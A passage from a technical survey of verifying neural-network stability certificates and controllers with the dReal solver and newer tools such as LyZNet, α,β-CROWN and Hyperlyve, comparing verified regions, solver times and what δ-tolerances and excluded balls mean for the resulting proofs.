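∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

Ψ is a function that is positive away from the origin. W is 0 at the origin and approaches 1 at the edge of the domain of attraction. For ẋ = −x + x³, whose trajectories converge to 0 exactly when they start in |x| < 1, choosing Ψ = 2x² gives W = x². Level sets of the true solution with c₂ close to 1 fill almost the whole domain of attraction, whereas training on an ordinary Lyapunov inequality does not encourage level sets that extend to the edge.

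Liu and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons each on 300,000 points and compared the verified regions with those from sixth-degree sum-of-squares (SOS) polynomials. The percentages apparently measure how much of the true domain of attraction each region covers.

| system | region, network | region, SOS | training (s) | verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 94.78% | 94.10% | 494 | 973 |
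| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.21% | 70.93% | 502 | 442 |
| two-machine power system | 82.34% | 18.53% | 473 | 3,375 |

The advantage is negligible in the first row and large in the last. The power system contains a sine, which the SOS method had to replace with a polynomial, so this comparison favours the network. The times come from a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor. The main text says verification took 200 to 2,000 seconds, but the power system's time falls outside that range. On the Van der Pol system with μ = 1, Liu and colleagues also ran Fossil 2.0, which verified a smaller region than LyZNet's quadratic function did.

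All three systems have two variables. On a ten-variable system, Liu and colleagues used quadratic functions and restricted each variable to a range. The local check took 0.19 seconds for ranges of [−1, 1] and 4.3 seconds for [−4, 4], but did not finish in twelve hours for [−10, 10]. Splitting the system into five pairs of variables and verifying them separately cut the time for the last case to about two seconds. They also verified neural functions for this system, but only after limiting the networks' complexity, and the regions were smaller than those from the quadratic functions.

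To check the local condition variable by variable, Liu and colleagues enclose the ellipse V_P ≤ c in a box. They print the bound |xᵢ| ≤ c/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of P, but the correct bound is |xᵢ| ≤ √(c/λ). With c = 0.25 and λ = 1, the printed box extends to 0.25 while the ellipse can extend to 0.5, so a program that used the printed formula would leave part of the ellipse unchecked.

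### When the linear part is zero

For ẋ = −x³ the matrix A is zero, so no suitable P exists and LyZNet's local check cannot start, although the system is stable. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) replaces the linear part with a homogeneous one. A vector field is homogeneous of degree d if scaling the state by s scales the field by s^d, as −x³ does with d = 3. Near the origin, f must equal an asymptotically stable homogeneous field f_d plus a remainder that shrinks faster than f_d.

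The network only adjusts a function V_p that is already known to work for f_d:

W(x) = tanh(V_p(x) · e^(N(x) − N(0)))

N is an ordinary tanh network. W is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights are, so the solver has only the decrease left to check. Let H be the expression inside the outer tanh. The quantity that Liu checks is

Φ(x) = ‖x‖^(1−d) · ∇(log H(x)) · f(x)

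Φ has the same sign as the rate of change of W but omits the factors that vanish at the origin. For ẋ = −x³ with V_p = x² and N = 0, Φ equals −2 everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined.

Inside a ball of radius ρ, a pen-and-paper bound replaces the solver. Suppose that Φ would be at most −η without the remainder and the network's correction. These two terms can raise it by at most

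β = M_q L ρ^κ + ρ L_G (M_d + L ρ^κ)

L and κ describe the size of the remainder, L_G bounds the slope of N, and M_q and M_d bound the gradient of log V_p and the size of f_d on the unit sphere. If β < η, W decreases throughout the ball. For ẋ = −x³ + x⁵ and a network with slope at most 1, the constants are η = 2, M_q = 2, M_d = L = L_G = 1, and κ = 2. At ρ = 0.5, β is 1.125, so Φ is at most −0.875 all the way to the origin. dReal then checks that Φ ≤ −ε outside the ball and that the level set stays inside the domain.

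Liu verified two systems with two variables each, using correction networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs on the two-machine power system and 346 seconds on the second system. The second system has no linear part, and its leading cubic part has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so SOS methods would fail on that part. For a ten-variable system, Liu tested about a million random points and found no violation in the level set, but describes this as numerical evidence rather than a certificate.

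### Controllers learned from data

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers systems whose equations are partly unknown. The user supplies a list of functions that may occur in the equations, such as x₁x₃ or sin x₁, and the method computes their coefficients from measurements. It then trains a controller and V together, subtracting each one's value at the origin so that both are exactly zero there. All states are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

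dReal checks the Lyapunov conditions outside a ball of radius σ. Inside, a quadratic function with matrix P takes over, as in LyZNet, but with a Taylor bound:

rate of change ≤ −(λ − K‖x‖) · ‖x‖²

λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and K combines P with the largest second derivatives of the controlled system. The quadratic function decreases along trajectories within a radius of λ/K around the equilibrium. The ball of radius σ has to fit inside an ellipse within that radius, so σ must stay below λ/K times √(λ_min(P)/λ_max(P)), where the square root is the ratio of the ellipse's shortest axis to its longest.

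| system | hidden neurons in each network | σ | σ must be below | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 80 | 0.1 | 0.8277 | 10⁻⁴ |
| magnetic levitation | 80 | 0.04 | 0.0617 | 10⁻⁴ |
| pendulum, noisy data | 50 | 0.05 | 0.2118 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the levitation example, the training loss penalizes V for falling at a rate below 0.01‖x‖². At the edge of the ball this is 0.000016, a sixth of δ, so dReal could have rejected a V that met the threshold exactly, but it returned unsat for the trained V.

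The inner part is less secure because Hu and colleagues estimate the largest second derivatives from many sampled points, which can miss a larger value between them. They also sample only inside the ball, although the ellipse around it extends slightly further. The levitation example has the least room for error, and its condition would fail if the true second derivatives were 55% larger than the sampled ones. None of this affects the proof outside the ball, but convergence to the equilibrium depends on the sampled estimate.

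Interval arithmetic would close the sampling gap. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) use it in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* to bound the second derivatives over an entire box, which gives the level of the first ellipse by a formula. They then enlarge the region with a quadratic function and a network, as LyZNet does, but also require every state to avoid obstacles and every step to land inside the domain. On a Van der Pol system with a circular obstacle, the quadratic level grew from 1.78 to 11.14. Verifying the networks with dReal took 402 seconds for this system and 3,491 seconds for a power system. For a second power system, with four variables and a network with two layers of 50 neurons, dReal did not finish within seven days, but the verifier α,β-CROWN succeeded. These proofs apply to the discrete-time equations, which Serry and colleagues obtained for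 the first two systems by taking steps of 0.1 time units.

### Random disturbances

Noise changes what a certificate can guarantee, because random disturbances can increase V. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) extends the LyZNet approach to systems with random noise whose strength depends on the state. It replaces the rate of change of V with the expected rate of change LV, which adds a term for the noise and the curvature of V. Near the origin, dReal checks that the second derivatives of LV_P stay close to their values at the origin. The difference is zero at the origin, so again the slack does not vanish there.

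The quadratic function V and the network W need nested level sets:

{W ≤ β₁} ⊆ {V ≤ c₁} ⊆ {V ≤ c₂} ⊆ {W ≤ β₂}

From a starting state x₀ in the largest set, the state stays there and converges to the equilibrium with probability at least

(1 − c₁/c₂) · (1 − W(x₀)/β₂)

The second factor bounds the chance of reaching the set V ≤ c₁ before leaving the largest set. The first factor bounds the chance of staying in V ≤ c₂ afterwards. If c₁ is a tenth of c₂ and W(x₀) is a fifth of β₂, the guaranteed probability is 0.9 · 0.8 = 72%. Without noise, the same nested sets would make both outcomes certain.

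On a noisy Van der Pol system, Su and colleagues verified the local condition up to level 0.3317 and then enlarged the ellipse to level 2.3151. They presumably checked LV_P ≤ −ε only between the two levels, because LV_P is zero at the origin, although they write that the inequality holds on the whole larger ellipse. The network, with three layers of ten neurons, gave a larger region than the quadratic and SOS functions. The region included states from which the noise-free system never converges. In 10,000 simulations from one such state, more than 10% of the trajectories reached the equilibrium.

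The method assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. A drone hovering in gusty wind does not meet this condition, because the wind keeps pushing it after it reaches its position.

### Proving a weaker claim instead

The approaches above still aim to prove that trajectories converge, using a better argument near the origin. In 2019 Gao and colleagues proposed changing the claim. An earlier definition shows why this was attractive. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines a "δ-complete Lyapunov test" that returns Success, or δ-Fail if the conditions fail under δ-perturbations for every choice of parameters. Under the usual strengthening, the conditions fail near the origin for every V, so a program that always returned δ-Fail would never be wrong.

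Standard stability requires that for every radius τ > 0, however small, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay within τ of it. ε-stability requires this only for τ ≥ ε. Inside the ball of radius ε, the system may do anything, such as circle the equilibrium forever. To prove it, Gao and colleagues use a function V and a smaller radius ε′ < ε, with positive numbers α, β and γ such that

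1. V ≥ α outside the ball of radius ε
2. V ≤ β inside the ball of radius ε′, with β < α
3. V falls at a rate of at least γ outside the ball of radius ε′

A trajectory that starts in the small ball can never leave the large one, because on the way out V would have to rise from at most β to at least α in a region where it only decreases.

Every condition now has some slack, so a small enough δ guarantees a proof. The example with ẋ = −x and V = x² uses ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.05, α = 0.007, β = 0.005 and γ = 0.001. The table lists the three queries for a violation, with δ = 0.001.

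| condition | query | weakened query |
|---|---|---|
| V ≥ α | x² ≥ 0.01 and x² < 0.007 | x² ≥ 0.009 and x² ≤ 0.008 |
| V ≤ β | x² ≤ 0.0025 and x² > 0.005 | x² ≤ 0.0035 and x² ≥ 0.004 |
| decrease | x² ≥ 0.0025 and 2x² < 0.001 | x² ≥ 0.0015 and 2x² ≤ 0.002 |

None of the weakened queries has a solution, so dReal must return unsat for all three. The excluded region can be very small. For a Van der Pol system and a sixth-degree polynomial V, Gao and colleagues used dReal to prove the conditions with ε = 10⁻¹².

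*Neural Lyapunov Control* omits the gap between β and α. The omission matters because its V for the pendulum, with an excluded ball of radius ε′ = 0.2, could prove ε-stability only for ε of about 1.8 or more.

Gao and colleagues also give two robust rules for barrier certificates. One requires trajectories near the barrier to move strictly inward. The other lets them cross the barrier by a bounded distance, and the solver has to confirm that bound by computing reachable states.

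| approach | requirement at the equilibrium | what it proves |
|---|---|---|
| LyZNet | exponentially stable | every trajectory from the verified level set converges to the equilibrium |
| Liu | stable homogeneous leading part | the same, including some systems whose linear part is zero |
| Hu and colleagues | exponentially stable | trajectories from a level set reach the ball; convergence from there depends on sampled derivatives |
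| Su and colleagues | stable linear part, and noise that vanishes there | convergence with at least a stated probability |
| ε-stability | none | trajectories that start in the small ball never leave the larger one |

Convergence to a point is a stronger claim about the equations than ε-stability, but it can be false for the physical system. Suppose a constant sensor error makes the actual system ẋ = −x + 0.001. The state settles at 0.001, so the origin is no longer an equilibrium and any proof of convergence to it fails. The ε-stability proof still holds, because outside the ball of radius 0.05, V = x² decreases at a rate of at least 0.0049, well above γ, and the conditions on α and β do not involve the dynamics.

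## Case 6: perception networks and the limits of size

Most certificate queries in the previous cases had two to six variables. A network that processes camera images has one input per pixel, so even a 16 × 16 image gives it 256. Halving the range of each pixel once produces 2²⁵⁶ boxes, or about 10⁷⁷.

### A generator in front of the network

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, avoid searching over pixels. They study a network P that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker, using an image from its front camera. In front of P they place a second network G, the generator, which draws the image. G needs only two numbers, the distance d in metres and the angle θ between the car and the marker. The query for a violation therefore has two variables:

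∃ (d, θ) in the cell : |P(G(d, θ)) − d| ≥ 0.25

An unsat answer proves that the estimate is off by less than 25 centimetres for every image that G generates from that cell, a small rectangle of distances and angles.

Serrano and colleagues trained both networks on 10,000 images from AirSim, a driving simulator, after reducing each image to 16 × 16 pixels in black and white. G has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons each and a sigmoid output layer that produces 256 pixels. P averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, passes the 64 averages to 64 tanh neurons and outputs a weighted sum. Together the networks have about 450 neurons.

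G's last layer turns each of its 64 values into one 2 × 2 block of pixels, and P starts by averaging each of these blocks. The 256 pixels therefore affect the estimate only through 64 averages, each of which depends on a single neuron. This makes the formula easier to solve than it would be for an estimator with overlapping filters.

In a second experiment, the lane marker could have a gap of variable width. A third variable, z, controlled the gap, and G learned the meaning of z from the images without labels.

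| | first experiment | second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| variables | d, θ | d, θ, z |
| permitted error | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| cells | 400 | 242 |
| proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| counterexample | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The first experiment took 208 hours on a machine with 24 processor cores. At most five cells ran at once, so the average time per cell was at most 2.6 hours. Proofs generally took longer than counterexamples.

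The paper gives two different regions for the first experiment. One passage has distances from −3 to −0.37 metres (negative values are left of the marker) and angles from −0.03 to 0.17 radians, while another has −3 to 0 metres and −0.1 to 0.2 radians. If the solver checked the smaller region, the proofs do not cover the last 37 centimetres before the marker.

The property in the second experiment is weak, because the distance varies only between −1 and −0.75 metres and the estimate may be off by 0.5 metres. A network that ignored the image and always output −0.875 would satisfy the property in every cell, yet the actual network had counterexamples in more than a third of them. The range of z was also narrow, from −0.1 to 0.1. If training pushed z towards a standard normal distribution, as is usual for this type of generator, the range covers only about 8% of that distribution.

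Serrano and colleagues say that a satisfiable answer gives concrete values for which the formula holds, but dReal guarantees this only for the δ-weakened formula. They do not give the δ they used. They tested the centre of each cell before running dReal, and any violation they found this way is real apart from rounding. A point returned by dReal needs the same test. The "undecided" group probably contains the δ-sat answers whose points failed this test, since they suggest repeating such cells with a smaller δ. These problems with satisfiable answers do not affect the 218 proofs.

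### What the generator leaves out

The proofs cover only images that G can generate. As d and θ vary, G's outputs form a two-dimensional surface in 256-dimensional space, and a real image almost never lies exactly on that surface. Strictly speaking, the proofs exclude even training images with a completely black pixel, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0. G's images scored 0.823 against the originals on a standard similarity index, where 1 means identical.

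To extend the claim to a real image x of the scene (d, θ), one needs a second bound:

|P(x) − d| ≤ |P(G(d, θ)) − d| + |P(x) − P(G(d, θ))|

dReal has bounded the first term on the right by 0.25. The second term depends on how far G's drawing is from the real image. For example, if one wrong pixel can shift the estimate by 5 centimetres, then six wrong pixels can shift it by 30, which is more than the proven error. Adding an unknown error to every pixel of G's output would cover this difference, but it would bring back 256 variables.

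G's mistakes can also cause false alarms. If G draws the marker in the wrong place, P may read the image correctly and still violate the property. Because a counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, an engineer can check for this by recreating the scene in the simulator and running P on the rendered image.

### Counting boxes

With two variables and a few hundred neurons, the first experiment still took days. A rough calculation shows how the work grows. Suppose interval arithmetic on a box of width h overestimates the output by at most K·h, and the property holds with slack m everywhere. The solver can discard the box once K·h is below m, so h has to be about m/K. If each of n inputs has a range of width w, the solver needs about

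(wK/m)ⁿ boxes

With w = 2, K = 5 and m = 0.1, the number of boxes is 100ⁿ, which is 10⁴ for two inputs and 10¹² for six. A program that checks a million boxes per second would take a hundredth of a second for two inputs, about 12 days for six, and more than 300 years for eight.

K depends on the network. As with the slack in Case 2, each layer can multiply the width of an interval by up to r, the sum of the absolute weights into a neuron. A neuron with ten inputs and weights averaging 0.5 in absolute value has r = 5. Several such layers in a row multiply their factors:

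| layers | K | boxes, 2 inputs | boxes, 4 inputs | boxes, 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 125 | 6 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

Doubling the weights doubles r in every layer, and so does doubling the number of neurons if the weights keep their size. In a three-layer network, either change multiplies K by eight. Much of this growth is an artifact of interval dependency. Interval arithmetic bounds the output as if all paths through the network could push it in the same direction at once, but for an actual input the contributions of positive and negative weights partly cancel.

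The table's estimates are pessimistic because a solver needs tiny boxes only where the slack is small. However, the slack of a Lyapunov condition falls to zero at the equilibrium, so the formula gives a finite number for such a condition only after the user excludes a region around that point.

dReal's contractors can also shrink boxes without splitting them, but they help less in wide and deep networks. Suppose the output is the average of N neurons, each between −1 and 1, and the query requires an output of at least 0.9. Even if all the other neurons are at 1, each neuron must be at least

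0.9N − (N − 1) = 1 − 0.1N

With two neurons, this bound is 0.8 and removes 90% of each neuron's range. With ten neurons it is 0, and with twenty it is −1, which removes nothing. Suppose each of the ten neurons is the tanh of a sum of ten neurons in the previous layer. The bound of 0 requires this sum to be at least 0. Nine of its terms can add up to 9, so the tenth only has to be at least −9, which it always is. The output condition therefore doesn't narrow the ranges in the previous layer, and the solver has to split boxes.

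### Bounds that keep track of the input

Bound-propagation verifiers such as α,β-CROWN reduce the overestimate by replacing intervals with linear functions of the input. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the verifier bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions, combines these bounds through the whole formula, and computes the minimum of the resulting linear lower bound over the box. If that minimum is too low to prove the property, the verifier splits the box. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

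The earlier function f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x − 1) shows the gain. On [0.375, 0.5], interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 1.017, but the true maximum is 0.924. Tangents at the midpoint, 0.4375, give

tanh(x) ≤ 0.4116 + 0.831 · (x − 0.4375)

tanh(x − 1) ≥ −0.5098 + 0.740 · (x − 0.4375)

The tangents are valid bounds because tanh curves downward for positive arguments and upward for negative ones. Subtracting them gives f(x) ≤ 0.9214 + 0.091 · (x − 0.4375), which is at most 0.927 on the box. The two terms in x nearly cancel, but interval arithmetic misses this because it treats them as independent.

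The error of a tangent shrinks with the square of the box's width. If the overestimate is K·h² instead of K·h, the number of boxes falls to about (w√(K/m))ⁿ. With the same numbers as before, this gives 200 boxes for two inputs and 8 million, instead of 10¹², for six. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with n, so the better bounds only allow more inputs before it becomes too large.

Wei and colleagues prove worst-case bounds on the number of boxes their branch-and-bound method needs, with and without derivatives. For a network with four inputs, a unit cube as the domain, a tolerance of 0.001 and steepness and curvature constants of 1, the bounds are about 1.6 × 10¹³ boxes without derivatives and 1.6 × 10⁷ with them.

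Splitting the input ranges does not work for image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) split the ranges of neurons inside the network instead. The natural place to split a ReLU neuron is 0, because it is linear on each side. Sigmoid, tanh and sine have no such point, so they compute good splitting points in advance and store them in a table. To choose which neuron to split, they estimate how much each possible split would improve the final bound, which dReal's default rule does not do.

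On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, this method raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. Each instance is a claim about small changes to a given input, unlike a certificate that has to hold on a whole region. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024.

### dReal against the newer methods

Wei and colleagues give the most direct comparison because they ran all the tools on the same PC. Each Lyapunov function V was a network with 128 tanh neurons in every hidden layer. dReal ran on the processor, α,β-CROWN on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and their own method on both. The table gives the average time over four runs that each tool took to prove that, outside a small ball, V is positive and decreases along trajectories.

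| system (states) | hidden layers | V positive: dReal | V positive: α,β-CROWN | V positive: Wei, CPU | V falls: dReal | V falls: Wei, CPU | V falls: Wei, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum (2) | 1 | 0.06 s | 0.93 s | 0.03 s | about 989 s | 0.79 s | 0.71 s |
| pendulum (2) | 2 | 55 s | 1.3 s | 0.04 s | > 1 h | 0.72 s | 0.71 s |
| pendulum (2) | 3 | > 1 h | 1.7 s | 0.05 s | > 1 h | 0.74 s | 0.62 s |
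| third-order system (3) | 1 | 33 s | 1.4 s | 0.04 s | about 107 s | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| cart and pole (4) | 1 | > 1 h | 2.6 s | 0.57 s | > 4 h | 89 s | 13 s |
| planar drone (6) | 1 | > 1 h | 14 s | 6.9 s | > 6 h | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| robot arm (8) | 1 | > 1 h | 11 s | 153 s | > 12 h | > 12 h | 9.5 h |

The two approximate dReal times exclude runs that hit the one-hour limit, which were two of four for the pendulum and three of four for the third-order system.

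The pendulum rows show the effect of depth alone, since the number of states stays at two. With a second hidden layer, dReal needed about 900 times as long to prove that V is positive, and with a third it did not finish within an hour. The time grew much faster than the count of boxes above, which multiplied by 25 per layer for two inputs.

The table shows that hardware only partly explains why solvers like dReal scale poorly, a problem Li and colleagues attribute to limited use of graphics processors. On the same processor as dReal, the method of Wei and colleagues took 0.05 seconds where dReal took over an hour. Moving their method to the graphics card made the drone check 14 times faster, a far smaller difference than the gap to dReal.

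Most of the advantage on larger systems comes from using first and second derivatives. When Wei and colleagues used only a bound on the function's steepness, the checks for the cart and pole did not finish in four hours on the graphics card. With the derivatives, the positivity check took less than a second and the decrease check took 13 seconds. On the pendulum, the simpler bound was slightly faster because two inputs need few boxes.

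However, the new method depends on networks whose steepness is limited by construction. The curvature bound of such a network grows only linearly with the number of layers, while in ordinary networks it grows much faster. dReal receives the same formula without these bounds, so the comparison does not show how the new method would perform on an arbitrary tanh network.

A success in their method can also be a weaker guarantee than an unsat from dReal. The algorithm may stop once its upper and lower estimates of the minimum differ by at most 10⁻⁶, which proves the condition only to within 10⁻⁶. For the cart and pole, V has to fall at a rate of at least 10⁻⁵ · ‖x‖, which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the edge of the excluded ball of radius 0.05. Because this is smaller than the tolerance, a run that stopped this way would not rule out that V rises slightly there. A run that stopped because all the lower bounds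 were nonnegative would leave no such gap, but Wei and colleagues do not report how the individual runs ended.

α,β-CROWN had its own problems. It proved the decrease condition for the pendulum in 4 to 9 seconds, but on the other five systems it failed with invalid numbers or an internal error. It also accepts only linear constraints on the input, so Wei and colleagues replaced the excluded balls with cubes, choosing their sizes in its favour.

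### Certificates made of flat pieces

A network with only ReLU neurons is linear on each of finitely many regions, which allows a different check. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists these regions and examines them one at a time.

One example is the network V(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|, with the system ẋ = −x + x³ on [−0.9, 0.9]. V is linear on each side of 0, and a linear function has its minimum over a region at a corner, so evaluating V at −0.9, 0 and 0.9 proves that it is positive away from the origin. On the right-hand region the slope of V is always 1, so V falls wherever −x + x³ is negative, which is true for all x between 0 and 0.9. This last condition involves only the system's dynamics. For general equations, Hyperlyve bounds the dynamics expression with linear functions and splits where necessary.

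The difficulty becomes the number of regions. The tool found 10,868 regions for a three-state system whose network had two layers of 24 neurons. A network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons had over 6 million, and listing them took about 16 minutes on a 64-core processor.

This approach also suits networks that take their input from a generator. TaxiNet, from a 2022 paper by Katz and colleagues on verifying image-based controllers with generative models, has two inputs and seven hidden layers with 1,064 neurons. Hyperlyve listed its 280,217 regions in 78 seconds. Listing the regions does not by itself prove a property, and the method would not apply directly to the sigmoid and tanh neurons used by Serrano and colleagues.

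Yarbrough and colleagues compared their entire training and checking loop with Fossil and LyZNet, which rely on dReal, and with a two-stage method that members of Li's group built on α,β-CROWN in 2025. Every run had a one-hour limit.

| system (states) | Fossil (dReal) | LyZNet (dReal) | α,β-CROWN method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum with tanh controller (2) | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
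| Lorenz system (3) | > 1 h | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| two-link arm with tanh controller (4) | > 1 h | > 1 h | error | 3,194 s |
| epidemic model (3) | 2.6 s | 150 s | not run | 7.0 s |
| epidemic model (4) | 3.1 s | > 1 h | not run | 6.3 s |
| epidemic model (7) | 642 s | not run | not run | 13 s |
| epidemic model (10) | > 1 h | not run | not run | 77 s |

These times are harder to interpret than those of Wei and colleagues because only the α,β-CROWN method used a graphics card and the certificates differ in size and type. On the epidemic models, Fossil trained one layer of ten neurons that square their input, and Hyperlyve trained three layers of eight ReLU neurons. On the pendulum, LyZNet used two layers of 30 neurons. A difference in time may therefore come from the training, the network or the solver.

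The tools also prove different things. Yarbrough and colleagues write that Hyperlyve certifies the whole given domain, while LyZNet certifies a region of attraction inside it. But conditions that hold on a domain prove convergence only from a level set inside it, as with the polynomial networks in Case 4, so the comparison of certified areas is biased towards Hyperlyve.

They also credit Hyperlyve with the smallest excluded region, a cube that extends 10⁻⁶ from the origin in each direction, compared with radii of about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil and 10⁻² for LyZNet. The LyZNet figure is misleading because LyZNet uses a quadratic function to cover the region around the equilibrium that the network's check leaves out.

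A second test is more informative because all the tools checked the same finished certificates. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck ran on a GPU, and Hyperlyve ran on the CPU.

| certificate (states) | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system (3) | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| two-link arm (4) | > 1 h | > 1 h | 143 s |
| epidemic model (5) | 140 s | > 1 h | 3.2 s |
| epidemic models (7 to 10) | > 1 h | > 1 h | 3.2 to 3.3 s |

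The ten-state model was as quick to check as the five-state model, which the box-counting formula would not predict. These certificates have only 24 neurons and produced between 46 and 256 regions in the runs with five or more states, so the number of regions mattered more than the number of states. Yarbrough and colleagues did not include dReal in this test.

Hyperlyve's proof of correctness assumes exact arithmetic, but the program skips any region whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a numerical threshold, so it could miss a violation in a very thin region. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), described a version with a weaker guarantee. That version handled a single hidden layer and sampled each region for violations. It was certain to find them only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so a "verified" answer from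 a finite run was not a proof.

### Where dReal is still used

dReal remains competitive on small problems. It proved the pendulum's V positive in 0.06 seconds, less than a tenth of the time α,β-CROWN needed. Fossil with dReal was also the fastest method on the epidemic models with three and four states, where both the equations and the certificate are polynomials. The newer papers by Liu, by Hu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues in the previous two cases likewise use dReal on small systems.

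Another reason to use dReal is its input language. A user can write an excluded ball, a level set or an "or" between conditions directly into the formula, and the dynamics can combine sines, exponentials and divisions in any way. α,β-CROWN takes a box of inputs and a formula built from operations it supports, and ReLU methods such as Hyperlyve restrict the certificate itself.

How a solver rounds also matters when the goal is a proof. dReal rounds outward, whereas α,β-CROWN returned wrong proofs in the SAT-ReLU tests described earlier, probably because of rounding. For a certificate with two or three states and one small hidden layer, dReal avoids this risk, often with seconds or minutes of computation.

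## What the cases share, and whether tolerances weaken the claims

A result from dReal usually comes with several small numbers, such as the tolerance δ, the radius of an excluded ball and a margin γ. Each affects the result in a different way. The table gives one main result from each case.

| case | what the solver established | δ | left out of the proof | margin in the query | answer relied on | assumed outside the solver |
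|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. heart-cell models | weak stimuli do not make the cell fire | 10⁻⁴ | longer runs, more jumps, other parameter values | none | unsat | the equations describe a real cell |
| 2. car with tanh network | the car never reaches the unsafe set | not stated | bends in the path | 10⁻⁶ | unsat | constant speed, no delay, same network in the car and the formula |
| 3. pendulum, exists-forall query | V is positive and falls at distances from 0.245 to 0.975 | 0.05 | states nearer or further away | 0.5, on 50V and its rate of change | δ-sat | a hand calculation for the other states |
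| 4. Neural Lyapunov Control | V is positive and falls outside a ball | 0.01 in training | ball of radius 0.1 or 0.2 | none, and relaxed conditions for two systems | unsat | a valid level set, stability inside the ball |
| 5. LyZNet and its successors | trajectories from a level set converge | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ in the runs by Hu and colleagues | nothing near the equilibrium for LyZNet | a minimum rate of decrease | unsat | exact equations with a stable linear part |
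| 6. distance from camera images | the error is below 0.25 m in 218 of 400 cells | not stated | the other 182 cells | none | unsat | real images resemble the generated ones |

In the five rows that rely on unsat, δ has no effect on the theorem. If a user repeats the pendulum check from Case 4 with a δ ten times as large and dReal returns unsat again, the theorem is the same. If the user instead makes the excluded ball ten times as wide, its radius grows from 0.2 to 2, and the theorem no longer covers a pendulum at rest tilted by up to 115 degrees.

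An exclusion does not weaken a claim if another argument covers the gap, as one does for the car's initial set and for the region around the equilibrium in LyZNet. In Case 4, no part of the published argument covers the excluded ball.

Relaxed conditions are harder to assess than excluded regions. For two systems in Case 4, the unsat answers apply to conditions that Chang and colleagues loosened by an unstated amount, so a reader cannot state exactly what was proved.

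The last column contains the largest gaps. For example, the proof for the pendulum assumes a motor that can supply up to 145 newton-metres, so it does not apply to a pendulum with a weaker motor, however small δ was.

### Where δ does enter the claim

δ matters when the answer the user relies on is δ-sat, as in the Lyapunov search of Case 3 and the claim in Case 1 that the heart cell fires above a threshold.

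δ-sat answers are also common in dReach's published benchmarks. Of the 19 runs that Gao and colleagues list in their 2014 paper on hybrid systems, 13 ended in δ-sat and 6 in unsat, with δ between 0.001 and 0.01. Some of these runs test control problems, such as whether a quadcopter can reach a given state. A δ-sat answer then gives a trajectory of the weakened model, which the real quadcopter may not be able to follow.

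Gao and colleagues ran a model of prostate cancer treatment at δ = 0.005 and again at δ = 0.002. Both runs returned δ-sat, after 346 and 363 seconds. This is mild evidence that the model can reach the target, but not proof, because a model that misses the target by less than 0.002 could give the same two answers.

### The case for taking δ-sat seriously

Gao, Avigad and Clarke mainly argue that a system should not count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. The 2014 paper goes further and claims that δ-decisions strengthen verification. An exact solver would classify a robot as safe even if it stopped a tiny distance from a wall, without warning that the margin was so small.

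The 2012 paper supports this reading. Gao and colleagues show that the δ-weakening of a formula is true exactly when the formula is true after each equation f = 0 is changed to f = c, for some constant c no larger than δ in absolute value. A δ-sat answer therefore always means that a nearby problem has an exact solution. For the bouncing ball in Case 1, which rises to 4.05 metres, the nearby problem could be the same ball with the limit at 4.05 metres instead of 4.1. If the limit is a ceiling and the builder's measurements are accurate only to within 10 centimetres, the warning is useful.

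They advise users to set δ according to the errors the system is meant to tolerate. This requires converting between δ and the physical error it allows. Suppose a discrete-time model of a parked cart sets its position at each step equal to its position at the previous step. With δ = 0.01, the weakened model lets the cart move a centimetre at every step, so after 500 steps it may be 5 metres away. If a step lasts 20 milliseconds, that is a drift of half a metre per second. If it lasts one millisecond, the same δ allows 10 metres per second.

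The argument also has a gap, because a δ-complete solver may return δ-sat for a fragile system but does not have to. The grid algorithm returned unsat for the two-neuron network at δ = 0.001, even though the network's output came within 0.0008 of the limit. An unsat answer therefore does not show that the system would stay safe under perturbations of size δ.

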